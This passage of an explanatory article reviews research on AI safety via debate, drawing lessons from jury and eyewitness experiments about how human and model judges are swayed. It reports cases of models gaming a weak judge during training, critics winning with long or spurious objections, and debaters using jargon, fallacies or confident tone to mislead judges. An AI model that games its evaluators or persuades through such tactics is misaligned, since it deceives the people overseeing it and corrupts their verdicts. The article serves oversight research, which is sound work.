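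Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research. One debater pointed out that Concorde was already flying passengers in 1976. The other denied that such aircraft worked and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges were not experts, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

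Among 92 people who each read one debate, the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 58%. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, it went from 51% to 49%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but it started from an unusually low level, and 58% of 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also answered before and after reading a debate, and discussed it only after their second answer. Including them, the share with the right answer rose from 48% to 59% among 324 people. That is clearly better than guessing, but still modest for judges choosing between a true statement and a false one.

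Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, although they were no more accurate. In the debate group, confidence rose from 58% to 68%. After consultancy, 23% of judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 20% switched the other way. After debate, 4% switched from right to wrong and 21% from wrong to right.

Discussion did not make judges more accurate. In one group, 63% were correct before they talked to each other and 62% were correct afterwards. Combining judges' votes may help more. When Carro and colleagues sorted judges of the same debate into artificial groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes, 65% of the groups reached the right answer.

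### An AI system that chooses its own answer

It is easy for debate to outperform a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Most AI models people consult today are right more often than that, at least on questions like these. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it reached itself.

At the acceptance rates in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges would be as accurate with a consultant that was right 70% of the time as they were with the debates. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would be 79% accurate, but they would be 90% accurate if they believed everything it said. These estimates assume that judges would treat such a consultant as they treated the assigned ones.

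*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people given extra help in judging a strong model's answers did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any such method had beaten open consultancy. They had tried only simple methods, on questions with two possible answers.

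This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use debate to get better answers from a model that is already honest and accurate. It matters less for debate's original purpose, which was to supervise a model that might mislead its judge. There, researchers need to know what happens when the model is wrong and persuasive, and they can learn little about that from an average dominated by right answers. Ideally, experiments would use open consultancy and report separately how often judges accept the model's errors.

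### Model judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer in training, so developers want models to do it. Carro and colleagues had several models answer without reading anything, then gave them the debates.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
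| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate and could be misled by it. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise that view for good reasons. The results may reflect how models follow conflicting instructions more than how debate changes beliefs. In Rahman and colleagues' study, model judges with assigned personalities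 and beliefs scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer the clearest account of when debate helps a model judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer but was less capable than the debater. In one pairing, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles alone and the debater 62.5%. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which a model solved the problem and then defended its solution. Debate added a critic, which was free to say that the solution was right.

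Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. With simpler instructions, one of the three gains was 7 points. In those three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often but rejected right ones about as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than more doubtful in general. The critic's freedom to agree probably matters, because an attack gives the judge less information when the critic must attack every solution.

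In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and once a critic had commented, the judge checked the solution itself much less often and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better checker and the judge verifies the critic's claims. With only five pairings, they can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. A later version of the research, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

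In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable judges did better in the debates they studied. More capable deceivers did not do better.

### Letting the judge ask questions

Almost all the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Letting the judge ask questions between rounds also made no measurable difference in preliminary runs, and they note that Khan and colleagues had found much the same. In Rahman and colleagues' study, wrong consultants misled judges who could ask questions. Asking questions may not help judges who don't know the subject well enough to know what to ask.

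A second model can do the questioning instead. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that breaks a model's explanation into simple statements, writes yes-or-no questions that follow from them, and works out how the model would answer if it were consistent. It then compares those answers with the model's actual answers. Suppose a model explains that it chose an answer because one person in a story was giving information. The program could ask whether that person was giving information in a reworded version of the question, and a "no" would count against the explanation.

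This tests whether an explanation is consistent with the model's other answers. A model can be consistently wrong, so passing the test doesn't show that the original answer is right. As with eyewitnesses, inconsistency is a useful warning only if it is more common when the answer is wrong.

### Training models to win

Rahman, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues did not train the models in their experiments to debate. The original proposal was to train models through debate, which makes the judge's task much harder because the models will learn any argument that reliably fools the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that such training could make judges more accurate.

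Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate could protect a weaker judge from a model that was learning to fool it. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each answer was right and stayed fixed during training. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

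Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy with a critic peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Avoiding a decline after the peak is useful because, on tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when to stop training. The judge may have stayed accurate for longer partly because the solver learned more slowly, since the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver.

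The result depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A judge that rejects nearly everything shows general doubt in an extreme form, and its verdicts are useless for training. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. In a similar experiment by L. Wells and co-workers (not the eyewitness researcher Gary Wells), solvers became more accurate, but critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

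Some errors take more words to explain than the 150-word limit allows. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic offset this.

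## Which lessons from the jury experiments apply to judges of AI systems?

A juror judges one witness at a time, so anything that makes jurors more doubtful changes their verdicts. The judge of an AI debate usually chooses between two answers, and becoming equally doubtful of both doesn't change which one looks better. General doubt is therefore mainly a problem when people question a single model, as in consultancy. Misleading signs, such as misplaced confidence, are a problem in both debate and consultancy.

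### Choosing between two answers

Signal detection theory gives the share of choices a judge gets right when exactly one of two answers is correct:

share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, so it reverses the z conversion. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. On average, the right answer seems more credible than the wrong one by d′. The judge's impression of each answer varies with a standard deviation of 1, so the gap between two independent impressions varies with a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right whenever the gap favours the right answer. The threshold c does not appear because the judge only compares the answers with each other.

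For the leading questions in the 1979 experiment, d′ was 0.35. Dividing by √2 gives 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is about 60%. When Wells and Leippe's questioner exposed witnesses' errors, d′ was −0.51, and the same calculation gives Φ(−0.36), or about 36%. The table applies the belief rates from these experiments to a judge who must accept or reject answers from one source that is right 90% of the time.

| Case | Right believed | Wrong believed | d′ | Correct about one source | Correct between two answers |
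|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, direct examination only | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 76% | 66% |
| Invented example, general doubt | 60% | 36% | 0.61 | 60% | 67% |
| Leading questions, 1979 | 84% | 73% | 0.35 | 78% | 60% |
| Wells and Leippe, errors left alone | 75% | 71% | 0.12 | 70% | 53% |
| Wells and Leippe, errors exposed | 38% | 58% | −0.51 | 38% | 36% |

General doubt lowers a judge's performance by 16 points when the judge evaluates a single source, but makes almost no difference when the judge chooses between two. Exposing the wrong kind of error seriously harms performance in both formats.

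The calculation assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, that the judge does not favor either side, and that the two impressions are independent. Independence is doubtful in a debate, where a point against one answer usually helps the other. If every gain for one side were an equal loss for the other, the formula would become Φ(d′/2), and a d′ of 0.35 would give 57%. A rival's rebuttal could also change d′, so the table restates the jury results in another format and does not predict how a debate would go.

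Judges of AI debates may well favor the side that speaks first, whether or not it is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so about six in ten sided with the first speaker either way. If equal numbers saw each order, only about 52% were right overall. But the study used only four stories, two for each speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain the result.

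AI judges can also favor one side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges awarded 71.7% of 60 debates to the side opposing the motion, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. Nobody knew which side deserved to win, and the researchers did not rely on the panel for their main findings.

General doubt also matters again if the judge knows which answer the model favours, because the judge can then settle the debate by deciding whether to trust the model. The first study in *Confirmation bias* is close to this situation. Its 192 participants each answered four questions about law, medicine or the invented language Lojban, with help from a model that they knew was usually right. All could question it freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

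Participants who had not read the arguments moved towards the model's answer by an average of 1.60 in log-odds, enough to take someone from 50% to 83% sure. Those who had read them moved by 1.07, enough to go from 50% to 74%. The arguments did not reduce trust significantly more when the model was wrong than when it was right. Participants who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong, but they would also have done so if the arguments had made them trust the model less on every question. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the other participants 69%, but the difference was not significant. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always believed the model.

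In some procedures that researchers call debate, the judge also accepts or rejects a single solution after a critic has attacked it. Kenton and his co-workers' experiment on mathematics problems used such a procedure, so a long-winded critic could push the judge into rejecting nearly everything.

### Confident and fluent answers

People respond to confidence in AI advice much as jurors respond to it in witnesses. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were surer of their own decisions when the AI system expressed high certainty (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it expressed low certainty (about 5.6). Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, and explanations made none. These effects are modest and concern how sure people felt, not whether they decided correctly.

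A model's certainty is often a poor sign of its accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems became less accurate on cases involving modern statutes but still rated their confidence between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which models writing in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. A judge who trusted the surer-sounding answer in that situation could do worse than by guessing, like the jurors who believed mistaken witnesses after the witnesses had rehearsed. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* found that debating models were also overconfident, even against copies of themselves, when each side had exactly an even chance of winning.

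The problem remains even when an opponent can reply. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of each debate to make it longer, fill it with jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit information introduced early on. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The sample was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

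The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But training would also select whatever sways the judge. If both debaters used these techniques equally well, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment tested only debates in which one side used them. Only 30% of judges could tell afterwards which side was using such a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

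A judge of an AI system may lack some of the clues that a witness's manner gives a juror. Smalarz and Wells's jurors told accurate witnesses from mistaken ones fairly well without cross-examination, perhaps because many of the mistaken witnesses sounded unsure. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wanted debate experiments to exclude "tells" such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time people need to invent a lie, because an honest person might win because of them and AI systems may not give them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether AI answers contain other signs of reliability. Tools for examining a model's internal workings might reveal such signs.

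### Small slips and consistent mistakes

Someone who catches a model in a minor factual slip may then reject its correct main answer, just as Wells and Leippe's jurors rejected accurate witnesses who had misremembered the room. No one seems to have tested this directly with AI systems. Researchers could easily do so by adding the same irrelevant error to half of a set of correct answers and half of a set of incorrect ones, then seeing which answers judges stop believing.

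The closest evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and co-workers, in which people had done well with help from a model, supposedly by cross-examining it. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, so this does not show that questioning misled anyone. But it suggests that people succeeded partly by using their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

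Questioning appears to have helped more in their own first study. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when first asked. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Participants in general moved towards the model's original answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but a shift of 0.80 would still take someone from 50% to 69% sure of a wrong answer.

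The researchers examined only successful conversations, so we don't know how often a contradiction led someone away from a correct answer. They also warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a skilled deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other, as a sincere eyewitness's can be.

Outside research does not always expose such mistakes either. In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, reading a model's answer and then researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Subject experts thought that, whenever the model was wrong, the list included at least one point likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Yet the two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time. Both also became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when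 those answers were wrong.

### Options that a court does not have

A developer can save a copy of a model and question it before anyone tells it that it was right or assigns it a side, but a court cannot question a witness as she was before the police encouraged her. The cross-examination rule for AI debates, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes, relies on being able to question a saved copy.

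Researchers can also put thousands of questions with known answers to the same model and count how often it contradicts itself when it is right and when it is wrong. A judge of AI systems could then use these rates to decide how much a contradiction matters, which jurors have to guess. This may be the most useful difference between the two settings. However, copies of a model can all make the same mistake, and rates measured on easy questions may not hold for hard ones.

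There is still little evidence that questioning copies of an AI system helps human judges. UK AISI points out that more recent debate experiments with people, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, did not use this kind of cross-examination, which human debaters can't fully imitate.

Judges of AI systems can also practise and learn whether they were right, as jurors seldom can. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and looking for people who judge debates unusually well. They draw on forecasting research, in which some amateurs consistently outperformed their peers and brief training improved accuracy for a year or more. They leave open whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others, which is crucial because developers want to use debate on questions without known answers.

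The slides that helped mock jurors respond to strong and weak identifications suggest that training could work. Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric still influenced participants after a practice round with immediate feedback, but one round is very little training. They also found that judges who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might help, although the judges who cited it may simply have been more careful or read debates in which such evidence was clearer.

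A developer can set aside the verdicts of judges who feel unsure. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the people who judged a statement just after reading a debate about it were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But this leaves many debates without a verdict. A cut-off of 85 kept only 28% of the verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75%.

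Adding more judges is less dependable. If each of three judges is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If a misleading sign lowers each judge's accuracy to 36%, the majority's accuracy falls to about 30%. In practice, the errors may not be independent. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help when jurors make different mistakes but can make matters worse when they share a bias. Jurors' shared trust in confident witnesses is a bias of this kind.

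Several AI judges on a panel may be copies of one model, so they can have more in common than a shared bias. Carro and colleagues gave judges on panels of AI models opposing beliefs and let them deliberate. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and assigned them different personalities, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. Diversity seems to have helped, though we can't tell from this experiment whether the models or the personalities were responsible.

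Perhaps the biggest advantage of debate is that the opponent may hold the evidence. A debater can sometimes point to the fact that proves the other side wrong, whereas a defence lawyer did not see the crime and usually can't do this with a sincere witness who is wrong. Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict by their human judges. In consultancy, by far the most common problem was that the judge failed to extract the key evidence. In debate, most errors occurred because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, especially by choosing bad quotations.

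This advantage depends on having evidence that settles the question. In Liu and colleagues' study, both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts, yet the judges were right only about half the time. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty, and much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. For questions like that, an AI debate may be more like a trial than a debate about a hidden passage.

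### From the courtroom to AI safety

The original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues assumed in its theory that judges were limited but made no errors, and left the performance of real people to experiments. In a 2019 paper, Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier that could help a good judge reach answers beyond the judge's unaided ability, but could strengthen a poor judge's biases. If so, debate does harm when judges fall below some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether people are above or below it. They called for experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, and listed law among the fields that could contribute. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, described by Barnes and colleagues, followed from that call.

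In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the human judgments used to train and supervise AI systems as "strikingly under-examined". Their related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, says that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biased judgment to people's evaluations of open-ended AI text.

Liu and colleagues say that courtroom argument inspired their experiment, and they recommend trying checklists like those proposed for trial judges. They also caution that their results may not carry over to fields such as science. This caution is fair, because researchers may be able to test a scientific claim with a calculation or a new experiment, but no one can repeat a theft to see who did it.

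The jury experiments could make judges of AI systems look either less reliable or more reliable than they are. Irving and Askell observe that social scientists mostly study people as they are, whereas AI developers can choose judges, train them and avoid questions they answer badly. Poor performance by untrained jurors therefore does not show that every judge of AI systems will fail. But Irving and Askell also stress that judges must do well against the best debaters. The witnesses and lawyers in the jury experiments had not practised against thousands of jurors to find out what fools them. Trained models could do something close to that, steering arguments towards a judge's blind spots, as Voudouris warns. Wherever training rewards winning, this seems the more serious objection, so the jury experiments may understate the danger that judges will be fooled.

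### Judging the same answers with and without the exchange

The following test for AI oversight is inferred from the jury experiments, but the jury researchers did not propose it.

1. Researchers collect answers that a model actually gave to questions with known answers, and include enough wrong ones to measure how judges respond to them.
2. One group of judges sees each answer with the model's explanation. Another group sees the same material followed by the exchange, which could be questions from the judge, a cross-examination or a critic's attack.
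3. Researchers report how often each group accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and calculate d′ and c from those rates.

Two groups of judges would choose between two answers after reading the same opening statements, but only one group would also read the replies. Researchers would report the share of correct choices separately for each speaking order. If judges know which answer the model favours, researchers would also separate the cases where that answer is right from those where it is wrong.

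The first study in *Confirmation bias* reported right and wrong answers separately, but every participant could question the model, so the study cannot show what questioning added.

The test would need to be larger than most of the jury experiments. Researchers would need roughly 300 independent judgments for each of the four belief rates, or about 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point increase in the gap between how often judges believe right answers and how often they believe wrong ones. Lebensfeld and Smalarz had 64 for each rate. The judgments should also cover many different answers, so that one unusually persuasive wrong answer cannot determine the result.
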